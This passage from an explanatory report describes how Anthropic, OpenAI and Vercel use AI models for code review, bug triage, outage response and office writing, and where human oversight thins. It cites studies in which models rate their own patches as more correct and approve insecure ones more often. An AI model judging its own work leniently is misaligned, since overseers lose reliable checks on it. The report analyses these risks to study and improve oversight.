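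Anthropic's largest example is from April 2026, when Claude produced more than 800 fixes for one class of API errors, which are failures in requests from one program to another. The fixes made these errors a thousand times rarer. People are slow to fix bugs like these because they first have to understand a lot of unfamiliar code. The engineer who oversaw Claude estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

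That estimate works out to slightly less than one fix per working day, which is plausible for difficult bugs in unfamiliar code. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the estimate doesn't mean the company saved four years of an engineer's salary. The benefit was the drop in errors, and Anthropic doesn't say how common the errors had been or how much of the engineer's time the project took.

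## How the code is reviewed

The practice of having a colleague read each pull request before it is merged dates from when people wrote code by hand and could produce only a limited amount.

### What a second reader is for

Code review is meant to catch faults. A colleague seeing the export-button repair for the first time may ask about large files, which its author never tested. Review also spreads knowledge, because the colleague learns how the button works and can repair it when the author is away. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a post by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare about its own review system, praises code review for both benefits but also calls it one of the most reliable ways to delay an engineering team. Across Cloudflare's internal projects, the median wait for a first review was often hours long.

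Approval also makes a second person answerable for the change. The Claude Code team assigns this role to a "code owner" for its most important code. Its members told Willison that a code owner is responsible for the quality of an area, such as the system prompt, and has to approve every pull request that touches it.

When a model reviews a code change in place of a colleague, it can catch faults, but nobody can hold it responsible for them. The team also loses what a colleague would have learned by reading the change.

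### Why review became the bottleneck

Anthropic says its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity. If reviewing an engineer's code took her colleagues an hour a day in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take eight hours and leave them no time for their own work. They would have to read faster, read less, or give some of the reading to a machine.

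Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much a slow stage limits the whole process:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of total time spent on the part that gets faster, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. Suppose a change needs ten hours of work, with six to write the code and four to decide what to build and to review and release the change. If p = 0.6 and s = 8, writing the code takes 45 minutes, the whole job takes 4.75 hours, and S is about 2.1. Even if writing the code took no time, the other four hours would remain and S would only reach 2.5. These numbers are illustrative. Anthropic names the law in its June 2026 essay and says it has already seen one sign of it: human review became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company.

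The law also helps interpret the eightfold figure. If engineers work the same hours and merge eight times as many lines, the total time per line, including review, has fallen to an eighth. Faster writing alone can't explain this unless everything else originally took less than an eighth of the time. People therefore very probably spend much less time reviewing each line than they did in 2024.

### How an automated review works

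In March 2026 Anthropic began selling a review tool that it had been running for months on nearly all its own pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), when an engineer opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel. They then check each suspected bug, discard false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The engineer gets a single summary comment and notes on particular lines. Large changes get more agents and a closer reading than trivial ones. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. The tool can't approve pull requests, so a human still makes that decision.

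Five to ten agents work on each review, according to the publisher O'Reilly's account of a talk by Cat Wu. Each has a slightly different task, and the system removes duplicate findings. The agents follow the code across several files, so they sometimes find faults in code that the author of the change never touched. In the storage software TrueNAS, for example, the tool found that an older bug next to the lines under review was silently wiping stored encryption keys. At Anthropic, it flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken authentication in a live service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem on their own.

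Anthropic published internal figures with the launch. Before the tool, 16% of pull requests received substantive review comments, and now 54% do. The tool finds issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had published no external benchmarks against competing tools and, when asked, gave no figures for bugs caught per dollar.

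The 16% figure shows that most changes got little discussion before the tool arrived. The later 54% presumably includes the tool's own comments, so the rise doesn't mean that people now read more closely. The low error rate depends on engineers recognizing wrong findings and marking them. Maja Trębacz, who worked on OpenAI's equivalent tool, said in a 2025 talk that she had several times dismissed a comment on her own code, and only after an hour of digging discovered that the model was right. None of the launch figures counts the bugs that the tool missed.

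The best evidence from Anthropic on how well automated review catches bugs is a retrospective test. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat site, before they reached customers. These bugs had got past the checks used at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real gain, though about two-thirds would still have got through. The benefit in practice depends on whether engineers act on the warnings and how many false alarms there are. Wu also told Willison that her team adds the pull requests behind incidents to the reviewer's tests. If Anthropic had already used any of the incidents in the retrospective test to improve the reviewer, it would probably catch a smaller share of new bugs.

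### OpenAI's choice between false alarms and misses

OpenAI's reviewer reads every pull request in the company's internal repositories. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they designed it around a worry about human behaviour: engineers will bypass a tool that is slow or keeps raising false alarms. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall, the share of real bugs that the tool reports, in return for higher precision, the share of its reports that are correct. They want each comment to maximise this quantity:

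P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

As an invented example, suppose a comment has an 80% chance of being right and, if right, would save an hour of later trouble. Checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The expected benefit is 48 − 10 − 4, or 34 minutes. A comment about a spelling mistake in a private notebook might save only one minute, so the expected result would be a loss of about 13 minutes.

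Trębacz and colleagues found that a model that could read the whole codebase and run code caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the diff. That model was an advance on CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to find errors in ChatGPT's code. People preferred CriticGPT's critiques of naturally occurring bugs to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, but Trębacz's team considered CriticGPT unsuitable for everyday engineering.

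When the newer reviewer leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version writes entirely, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% for code that people wrote. The comments on Codex's code may be less useful, or engineers may care less about small faults in code they delegated.

Wu said her team at Anthropic instead wanted a review that the process could rely on, so it plotted the number of agents against the share of bugs they found and picked a setting with very high recall. A tool that comments only when it has strong evidence suits an engineer who will read the change anyway. If nobody else reads the change, that high bar for commenting is a weakness, because a clean result may only mean that the evidence for a suspected bug fell short of it.

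### Where people have stopped reading

According to O'Reilly, the human reviewer of most pull requests at Anthropic skims for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumes that the automated review has checked whether the code works. Wu told Willison that by July 2026 the Claude Code team was increasingly leaving Claude alone to review changes to the product's "outer layers", though code owners still read every change to its core.

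The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed everything. The team dropped human review for particular files once the automated reviewer was, in Wu's words, "catching 100% of the issues there". After an incident, the team looks at the pull requests that caused it and works out how the automated reviewer could have caught the fault. This is careful, but the 100% can only cover issues somebody found, and human review was one way of finding them. Once people stop reading a file, the team learns about a missed fault from a failed test, a complaint or an outage.

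Anthropic has also made engineers responsible for their own changes from start to finish, including bugs that appear after release. Wu explained that junior engineers could otherwise send out large numbers of pull requests and overwhelm senior colleagues with code that might not have been tested much. Engineers still have to understand every line an agent writes for them, at least for now. If they do, each change has one person who understands it well. But an engineer who runs several agents at once will find it hard to understand every line, and fewer colleagues are now in a position to notice if she doesn't.

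The OpenAI team that built a product without hand-written code has given up more human review than any other group described here. Lopopolo writes that people may review its pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the code until all the agent reviewers approve it. Few checks can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often lets the work continue and reruns the test later. Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible where a team produces little code. He argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can read.

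In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview, he says that most human review now happens after the merge. He compares himself to a technical lead over 500 people, who can't read every change and instead reads a representative sample to see where teams are struggling. He adds what he learns to the written rules. When a missing time limit on a network request sets off an alert, he can have Codex fix it and add a rule that every network request needs a time limit. The review agents can then apply that rule to later changes. People still decide when to prepare a release, and a person must approve a basic test of the application before it is released to users.

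At first, the agent that wrote the code accepted every comment from the review agents, so some changes went through repeated revisions without reaching a final version. The team told the reviewers to lean towards merging and leave out minor points, and it let the writing agent postpone or reject comments. This helped the agents finish changes but made the review more lenient.

A fault is easy to put right when somebody notices it soon and it does little damage in the meantime. Lopopolo's team worked under those conditions. It was building a desktop application in a new codebase, and merged changes weren't released to users automatically. He told Latent Space that the application wasn't infrastructure that has to run almost without interruption. A fault that leaks customers' data does serious harm even if an agent repairs the code quickly.

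### Two checks by the same model

A second check is most useful when it catches faults the first one missed. Suppose two automated checks each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the second check catches 70% of what the first one missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same fault 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5% of the time, so the second check catches only 35% of what the first one missed. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any company's reviewer.

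When one model family both writes and reviews code, the writer's and reviewer's mistakes are likely to be somewhat correlated. At OpenAI, the same underlying model does both. If the model learned something wrong about how a library behaves, it may write a faulty call to that library and later judge the call correct. The reviewer may also misread an ambiguous request in the same way the writer did. Running ten agents helps less if they all share the misunderstanding.

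Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's code. It consistently found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code when it used less computation. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in difficulty, which is the explanation the team suggests. The team judged the reviewer to be similarly effective on both kinds of code in daily use.

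Outside the companies, *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that irrelevant cues, such as which of two answers came first, often pushed two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family in the same direction when they judged code. Larger models may be less easily swayed. In a study of scientific reviewing, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. The study covered papers rather than code, but its results support adding a model to a group of human reviewers more than replacing the group with several models.

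A model may also be lenient towards code because it wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them from 2025. The models rated their own patches as more correct and less risky, and approved insecure ones more often. The effect on approvals was greatest when the patch appeared in an earlier turn of the same conversation, which is a reason to start each review in a fresh session.

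Other researchers doubt that such preferences are about authorship. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests confused bias with quality, since a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right. *Style, Not Self* (2026) addressed this by having a third, neutral model judge the same pairs of solutions to short programming exercises. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, chose its own solution over one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek 75.2% of the time. Google's Gemini, the neutral judge, chose Claude's solution 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek's own model chose it 64.2% of the time. But much of Claude's preference was for documentation. Where only one solution had an explanatory note, Claude picked it 84% of the time, and it showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which also had notes. After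 the researchers normalised the code to remove such differences in style, no preference was statistically significant.

Favouritism may therefore be a smaller problem than it first appeared, and a company may be able to fix part of it by removing comments and labels before the review. That would not fix shared blind spots, because even an impartial reviewer misses a fault that it doesn't recognise as one.

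An AI company can make the second check more independent by using another developer's model. That model's errors should overlap less with the first model's, but probably still overlap somewhat, because developers train on much of the same public text. But the company has commercial and security reasons not to show a rival its unreleased code. It can also use tests, which run the program and don't rely on a reader's opinion of it. Tests lose much of this advantage if the model that misunderstood the request also writes them, so a person should at least check the expected result of each important test.

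A company can also have people carefully read a random sample of merged changes, whatever the automated review concluded. This shows roughly how often the tool misses something and keeps the readers familiar with the code. But sampling works badly for rare faults. If one merged change in a hundred contains a serious fault, a random sample of 100 changes has a 37% chance of containing none. For code where a single fault could do great harm, it is safer to read every change, as Anthropic's code owners do.

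### Approving without comment

All these remedies assume that people keep using their own judgement. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee. In her talk of the same title as the paper, Trębacz said that OpenAI was already seeing people rely on the tool in this way. The company indirectly measures this by tracking how often problems remain despite the review, and the results suggested that over-reliance was not yet prominent. This evidence is an observation from inside one company, not an experiment on how people respond to the tool's advice.

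Suppose, for illustration, that a careful human reader catches 60% of faults and the tool catches 50%. If they work independently, 20% of faults get past both. If people stop reading when the tool finds nothing, 50% get through, which is worse than the 40% that human readers would miss without the tool.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of how human review changes under pressure, though the company it covers doesn't make frontier models. The company is a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The analysis covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm supplied its records but took no part in the analysis.

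By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Part of that rise came from changes that affected the whole firm. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they attributed an increase of about 1.46-fold to AI use. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

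The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. People approved around half without comment, as before, but the number of these approvals grew because the total was much larger. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Because there were more reviewers, the number of commented reviews still increased across the firm. If these percentages and the 3.1-fold growth use the same baseline, the number of pull requests with a written human review rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

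A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say, so a silent approval doesn't prove over-trust. Human review also still slowed AI-written code, which took about 20% longer than other code to get from its first human review to a merge, after adjustments for author, month and size, and drew about 9% more human comments.

The firm's basic measures of quality changed little. The proportion of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the proportion that undid an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They are right not to claim more, because a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once the standard for merging has changed, and counting reversals misses faults that nobody has noticed or that engineers repair with a new change. Bug-fix pull requests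 per developer grew by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones, but they found no sign that AI-written changes led to more fixes by the same author within two weeks.

The firm resembles a frontier developer in having keen managers and no limits on staff spending on AI tools. But much of a frontier developer's code trains and tests models, and a fault there may produce a wrong result that researchers believe, without crashing anything or leading anybody to undo the change. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer has exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets that the company had trusted. A count of reversed pull requests would be unlikely to reveal such problems.

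## Sorting bug reports, handling outages and answering staff questions

Some faults get past every review, and the company learns about them from customers, monitoring software or its own staff. At Anthropic, Claude handles much of this reporting. Part of the work is triage, which means sorting reports by kind, urgency and owner. Someone who receives a trivial report can see that the model was wrong to pass it on, but an important report that the model sets aside may go unnoticed, because the sorting is meant to save people from reading the reports it sets aside.

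### Bug reports for Claude Code

Anyone can report a bug in Claude Code through its public GitHub repository. *Claude Code Issue Tracker*, by the GitHub user azkore (2026), describes how these reports are handled. Claude Opus 4.6 researched and wrote it in response to azkore's questions, so the figures deserve some caution, although they come from public records. In the roughly 13 months to March 14, 2026, the repository received 32,769 reports. Nearly 6,000 were still open, and about 2,000 new ones were arriving each week.

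Two models read each new report. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks for earlier reports of the same problem and posts a comment listing any it finds. Claude Opus 4.6 adds labels, which can mark the report as a bug, as unrelated to Claude Code, or as missing the steps to reproduce the problem. Its instructions allow it to add and remove labels but not to post comments.

Simple scripts then close reports on a timer. Suspected duplicates and reports labelled "invalid" close after three days. Reports that lack details close after seven days if the reporter doesn't supply them. A report with no activity for 14 days is labelled "stale" and closes two weeks later. Another script locks each report seven days after it closes, so nobody can add a comment.

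None of these steps requires an Anthropic employee. The person who filed a report can keep a suspected duplicate open by giving the bot's comment a thumbs-down, and ten thumbs-up votes keep a report from being closed for inactivity. Azkore estimates that bots made between 49% and 71% of the 26,792 closures up to that date. Just over 10,000 closed reports were labeled as duplicates, and about 8,600 had one of the two labels for inactivity. A report closed for either reason may describe a bug that nobody has fixed.

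Closing a true duplicate does little harm if the earlier report is still open and somebody is working on it, but it can leave a problem with no open report if the earlier one has closed too. People who follow the closing message in one of Anthropic's scripts will open a new report if the problem is still relevant. The duplicate checker can then match the new report to the locked one, and the new report closes as well. Duplicates also split votes, so if 30 people with the same problem spread their votes evenly over six reports, each gets five, and none reaches the ten that would protect it.

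Azkore found at least 12 reports about one family of bugs. Users can name a Claude Code session to find it again later, but the name disappeared from the list of past sessions after a few more exchanges. Some users worked out the cause and proposed fixes. Claude Code stored the name on one line of the session's file but searched for it only near the end, so new text pushed it out of range. Over two months, no known Anthropic employee commented on any of the 12 reports. Seven were closed, four of them as duplicates. An engineer did reply to a related report and promised to raise it with the team, but the bug was still there on March 14.

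Azkore blames poor prioritisation. But Anthropic's internal discussions aren't public, and the team may reasonably have decided that a missing name could wait. An outsider can't tell whether the team made that decision or nobody on it read the reports.

Anthropic did find one clear error in the process. According to its programmers' notes on changes to the scripts, the timer ignored comments people posted after a report got its label, so reports closed even when users had replied to the warning. The programmers made the script check for replies and extended the ten-vote protection, which had covered only requests for improvements, to all reports. An earlier change fixed a related problem, in which reporters saw no explanation for some labels until the closing message arrived days later.

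Wrongly closing a report can deprive Anthropic of information about its own product that it has no other way to get. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback, and they became more frequent and persistent only later in August. The company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", a line Willison quotes in a blog post. Customers were also the ones who noticed when Claude Code got worse in spring 2026. In cases like these, the number of people complaining is evidence, so a system that closes repeated reports should at least keep counting them.

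### Outages

A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of model-training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers involved. Anthropic reports that Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure one used for debugging, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that estimate. The company also chose this case to show what Claude can do with hard problems, so other outages may not go as well.

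Alex Palcuie, who works on the team that keeps Claude running for customers, gave a more mixed account in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in March 2026. People often ask him whether Claude now fixes its own outages, and he says no.

Palcuie does consider Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked Claude to look into rising errors on Claude Opus 4.5. It traced them to the code that processes images and noticed that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 set up in the same period with the same email template. The rest of the batch hadn't sent any requests. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said that he would have recorded an ordinary bug and wouldn't have called in the team that handles account abuse.

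Palcuie trusts Claude much less to explain why something broke. For example, it repeatedly misdiagnosed one kind of outage. When Claude answers a customer, the servers process the whole prompt and keep the intermediate results in a cache, so that they don't have to repeat the work for every new word. If the servers lose the cache, they suddenly have to process many prompts again, and the team hasn't set aside enough computing power for that. On Palcuie's charts, requests roughly double at the moment errors appear. Each time he asked Claude about such a chart, it said that demand had gone up and that the team should add servers, when the team actually needed to repair the lost cache that had caused the problem.

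Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He could add the explanation to its standing instructions, but he expects it to confuse correlation with cause in other situations that nobody has written down. He also worries that a new colleague would accept the capacity explanation immediately, while an experienced engineer who has seen this outage before would know to check the cache.

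The training-job case went better at least partly because Claude could change a setting and see whether the crash stopped. That is much stronger evidence of the cause than two lines rising together on a chart. Palcuie uses a similar test on live services. He gives Claude the time of an incident and has it list recent changes that might have caused it. If one is easy to undo, he undoes it and checks whether the errors fall. This is less practical when a change is hard to reverse or the test could interrupt service for customers.

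#### Deciding whether to wake an engineer

Another Anthropic team runs continuous integration, the system that builds and tests code changes. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes how Claude became this team's first responder. Claude reads every relevant alert, compares it with written criteria, and decides whether to page the engineer on call or let the alert wait until morning. For example, a rule might be to page someone if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a known release period, and otherwise to write a note in a log.

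Once an incident is open, several agents search logs, measurements and recent changes in parallel. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after the incident opens. When the fix is a code change, Claude usually prepares a pull request, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and releases. Malhotra says that Claude doesn't always identify the right cause the first time and that the team can redirect it during an investigation.

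The 14-minute figure starts when an incident is opened, so it leaves out any alert that Claude wrongly decided could wait. Someone woken by an unnecessary page will probably ask for a better rule, but nobody complains about a missing page until the damage shows. As a partial safeguard, anyone at Anthropic can open an incident without waiting for an alert.

Malhotra gives an example of why people need this option. At ten one night, a colleague told him that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared that morning, when somebody switched on a feature, and said it would be safe to switch the feature off. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed the repair had worked. The diagnosis was quick, but it came hours after the tests disappeared, when a person raised the problem. A test that doesn't run can't fail, so it may never set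 off an alert.

Claude also records each resolved incident in the team's log and reads the log before every new investigation, which helps it recognise recurring faults. But if the log gives the wrong cause for one outage, Claude may start the next investigation with a mistaken idea of the cause.

Palcuie's team takes precautions against this in its postmortems, the reports engineers write after an outage. Claude drafts them from chat messages and meeting transcripts. Palcuie finds the drafts readable but too quick to settle on a single cause, when most outages have several. Claude also lacks knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why a team never tested its backup database. The team tells Claude to insert a "TODO" wherever it is unsure, and treats a postmortem as official only after people have resolved every TODO. This works only when Claude recognises that it is unsure. It gave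 the capacity explanation confidently, so a draft about the lost cache might have had no TODO next to the error. Palcuie also asks engineers to review a draft before sharing it, which gives them a chance to catch such mistakes.

### Questions from staff

Anthropic's employees now ask Claude some questions they used to ask each other. In Anthropic's guide to how its teams use Claude Code, the product's developers say they ask it about unfamiliar code instead of waiting for a reply on Slack. The data infrastructure team has new data scientists use Claude Code to learn the codebase. Claude picks out the relevant files and explains which data sources feed each dashboard, work that previously required a data catalogue.

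In these exchanges, the model decides which files matter and what to leave out of the answer. Usually only the person who asked checks the answer, and they may not know enough to see what is missing.

Staff can sometimes check a model's advice by seeing whether it fixes the problem. When a group of Anthropic's servers stopped accepting new work, the data infrastructure team gave Claude screenshots of its dashboards. Claude guided the team through the menus of Google's cloud service to a warning that the system had run out of network addresses, and supplied the commands to add more. The team didn't need to call in a networking specialist, and it could see whether the servers started accepting work again. A specialist might still have asked why the addresses had run out, or whether the same thing was about to happen elsewhere.

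Other answers are harder to check. Anthropic's security engineers must approve some infrastructure changes before they take effect. They paste the plan for a change into Claude Code and ask what it will do and whether they will regret it. According to the guide, this makes approvals much faster. But if Claude's summary leaves out a dangerous line and the engineer relies on the summary, nothing about the approval will show the mistake. The summary is safest when engineers also read the plan themselves, particularly if the change would be hard to undo.

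When someone asks a question in a shared Slack channel, other colleagues may also correct a wrong answer, and one who knows the system may realise that the question itself rests on a mistake. Colleagues don't see a private session with Claude. The people who maintain a system may also never hear about questions that went to Claude. If ten newcomers asked them about the same confusing table, they would learn that it needs a better description. The data infrastructure team partly makes up for this by asking Claude to suggest improvements to the documentation at the end of each session.

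### Checking what the model set aside

Vercel, a software company that doesn't train frontier models, has tried to measure its own sorting errors. It maintains Next.js, a widely used tool for building websites, and had 2,244 open bug reports on August 10, 2026. Hernanz (2026) explains in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* that Vercel used to close reports after two years without activity, a limit it later shortened to 18 months. It closed some reports that it should have kept, because an old report could describe a real bug that nobody had looked at again.

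Vercel then built an agent to investigate each report. It reads the discussion, searches for related fixes, tries to reproduce the bug on current versions when necessary, and looks for evidence against its first conclusion. An investigation takes 30 minutes on average. At first the agent couldn't close reports, and Vercel's staff read the evidence behind every result. By September 4 people had closed 1,462 reports, including some outside this review, and 37% of those 1,462 were about bugs that Vercel had already fixed.

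Claude Code gets about 2,000 new reports a week, and investigations of this length would keep six agents busy around the clock. Spending five minutes reading each result would take staff about 167 hours a week, or roughly four full-time jobs. Anthropic could pay for that staff time, but it might reasonably prefer to use it for fixing bugs.

Vercel also gave people 14 days to have a closed report reopened, and only three of the 1,462 were. Hernanz takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right. The low number is encouraging, but some reporters had probably stopped using Next.js or forgotten their reports, and for recent closures the 14 days weren't over. If only one in ten people with a wrongly closed report asked to have it reopened, three reopenings would mean about 30 mistakes, or 2% of the total. Vercel could get a better estimate by having someone reinvestigate a random sample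 of closed reports.

The company now lets agents close up to 25 of the clearest cases a week without human involvement. A second agent first looks for reasons to keep each report open, but the two agents may share blind spots, as in code review.

Anthropic could sample the alerts that Claude leaves until morning in the same way, and have an engineer judge them without seeing Claude's decision. Answers to staff questions are harder to audit, because there is no set of rejected items to search and a misleading answer may look as good as a correct one. The people who maintain a system could read a sample of what Claude tells their colleagues about it.

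## Writing documents, messages and public statements

Lawyers, recruiters, marketers and managers at AI companies also use the models, and much of what they produce is text that other people read and act on. No test can catch a misleading memo the way one can catch a broken program. There is also less evidence about this use than about coding. Anthropic counts the lines of merged code that Claude wrote, but neither its guide to how its teams use Claude Code nor OpenAI's paper on Codex reports how many memos or emails the models wrote, or how many were accurate.

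### What staff ask for

For their paper on OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues had a model sort requests to Codex by the outcome the user wanted. Two categories cover most office writing: "knowledge artifacts", such as reports and memos, and "collaboration". Both were common among OpenAI's developers and non-developers. Collaboration made up a larger share of use among managers and executives than among other staff. According to OpenAI, knowledge work was the largest category in finance, marketing and operations. OpenAI's employees did more web searching and more work with internal knowledge than business customers did.

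No researcher read the messages, so the data show what people asked for, but not whether they edited the result or sent it to anyone. The breakdown by seniority is based on output tokens, so a 40-page report counts for far more than a two-line email approving a launch.

About half of the collaboration conversations at OpenAI used a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for a recurring task. A skill might contain a team's writing standards or the steps for a weekly report. Skills save people from explaining the task each time, but a bad instruction can affect every report written with it.

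### Drafting, summarising, searching and sending

Anthropic's growth marketing team, which buys online advertising, had only one member, a non-engineer, when Anthropic described its work. That person built a system that reads a file of hundreds of existing ads, picks out the weak ones and drafts replacements. One agent writes headlines of up to 30 characters and another writes descriptions of up to 90. The team says writing ad copy now takes 15 minutes instead of two hours.

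The system can draft hundreds of ads in minutes, and reading 300 of them at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. The marketer can leave some of the checking to the public, because an ad that nobody clicks on has failed, but clicks don't show whether an ad is true. The system also keeps a log of earlier experiments to use when writing new ads, so if an exaggerated claim attracted customers, later drafts might well repeat it.

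Summaries are harder to check than drafts because a reader can't tell from a summary what it leaves out. Anthropic's security engineers ask Claude to explain infrastructure plans and to condense several sources into troubleshooting guides, which they use as background when they debug real problems. A warning missing from a guide can mislead everyone who uses it, not just the person approving a single change.

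Searching company knowledge adds the risk that the model finds the wrong document, or one that the person asking shouldn't see. Anthropic's finance staff can describe a task in plain text, such as querying a dashboard and producing a spreadsheet, and Claude Code carries it out. An employee who can't read the queries may not notice that one of them used last year's definition of revenue. For sensitive data, Anthropic's data infrastructure team recommends giving Claude access through a dedicated connector instead of a general command-line tool, because this gives the team more control over what Claude can reach. Claude can still give a wrong answer using data it is allowed to reach.

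Sending a message is the hardest step to undo. Managers in Anthropic's legal department have built tools that automate weekly team updates and track legal reviews. Lawyers flag items with a button instead of maintaining a spreadsheet. The guide doesn't say whether a manager reads each update before it goes out. If an update lists a review as finished while a lawyer still has doubts, another team may start work because of it, and a correction the next week could come too late.

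A person can also make the decisions and leave the tedious parts to Claude. When Anthropic's designers needed to remove the words "research preview" from a product, Claude found every place they appeared, and the designers agreed the new wording with the legal team as they went. This took two 30-minute calls instead of a week of messages. The lawyers knew what they were approving, and an ordinary text search could confirm that none of the old labels remained.

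### How a summary loses an objection

Suppose five engineers comment on a planned release. Four support it, and the fifth, who ran the main safety test, thinks the test was too short. A model summarises the discussion for an executive: "The team supports the release, with minor concerns about testing." The executive doesn't learn that the objection came from the person who knew most about the test, although nothing in the summary is plainly false.

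People write summaries like this too, but a colleague who attended the meeting may remember how strongly the fifth engineer felt. A model working only from the written comments lacks that information. Automatic summaries also take little effort to produce, so a company may use more of them in sequence. Suppose a team's notes become a department summary, then a weekly report, then an executive briefing. If each step has an 80% chance of keeping a particular caveat, the caveat reaches the executive only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The 80% is hypothetical, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports a measured rate in the accounts described here.

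Palcuie, who works at an AI developer, complains that Claude's draft outage reports attribute the outage to a single cause too readily. This is one engineer's experience with one kind of document, but a manager who read only such a draft would be more certain of the cause than the evidence justified.

Demand for summaries will probably grow, because models also make documents easier to produce. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes OpenAI's argument that Codex can gather the relevant context from files and messages in different programs. This would help anyone with too much to read, but a model would then determine what counts as relevant, often for someone who has no time to check the rest.

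A team can reduce the risk by asking for objections to be quoted directly, with the objectors' names and a link to the full discussion. Better still, the fifth engineer could read the summary before the executive does, since she is the person most likely to notice that her objection is missing.

### Drafts that nobody has thought through

People who write a plan themselves have to work through it. A manager explaining how the company will move customer records to a new system will probably have to say what happens if the move fails halfway. If she asks a model for the plan, she may get a sensible timeline and a section on risks without considering that question. Readers also used to be able to tell from a confused memo that its author was confused, and they lose that sign when a model writes it.

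The work then moves to the reader. If the manager saves two hours but six colleagues each spend half an hour discovering that the plan doesn't say what to do if the move fails, the company has lost an hour, even though the manager seems more productive. These numbers are illustrative, but a study of this problem has to measure readers' time as well as the writer's.

The available field evidence doesn't show whether people think less when they write with AI. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, which gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved meaningful time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that the quantity or mix of their tasks changed. The savings could have come from less typing alone or partly from less thinking. The OpenAI paper doesn't test the question on the company's own staff.

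One habit of Anthropic's security engineers could make the problem worse. They give Claude samples of their writing and their formatting preferences so that its documents are ready to paste into Slack or Google Docs. This saves tedious editing, but it also makes a document that nobody has thought through look like one the team wrote with care.

Models can also help people think. Anthropic's designers use Claude to map out error states and unusual cases while designing a product, some of which they would otherwise have discovered during development. The manager could similarly write a rough plan herself and ask the model what she has missed. She would still have to decide what to do about each gap, which she could skip if she asked for a finished plan.

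### Anthropic's rules for job applicants

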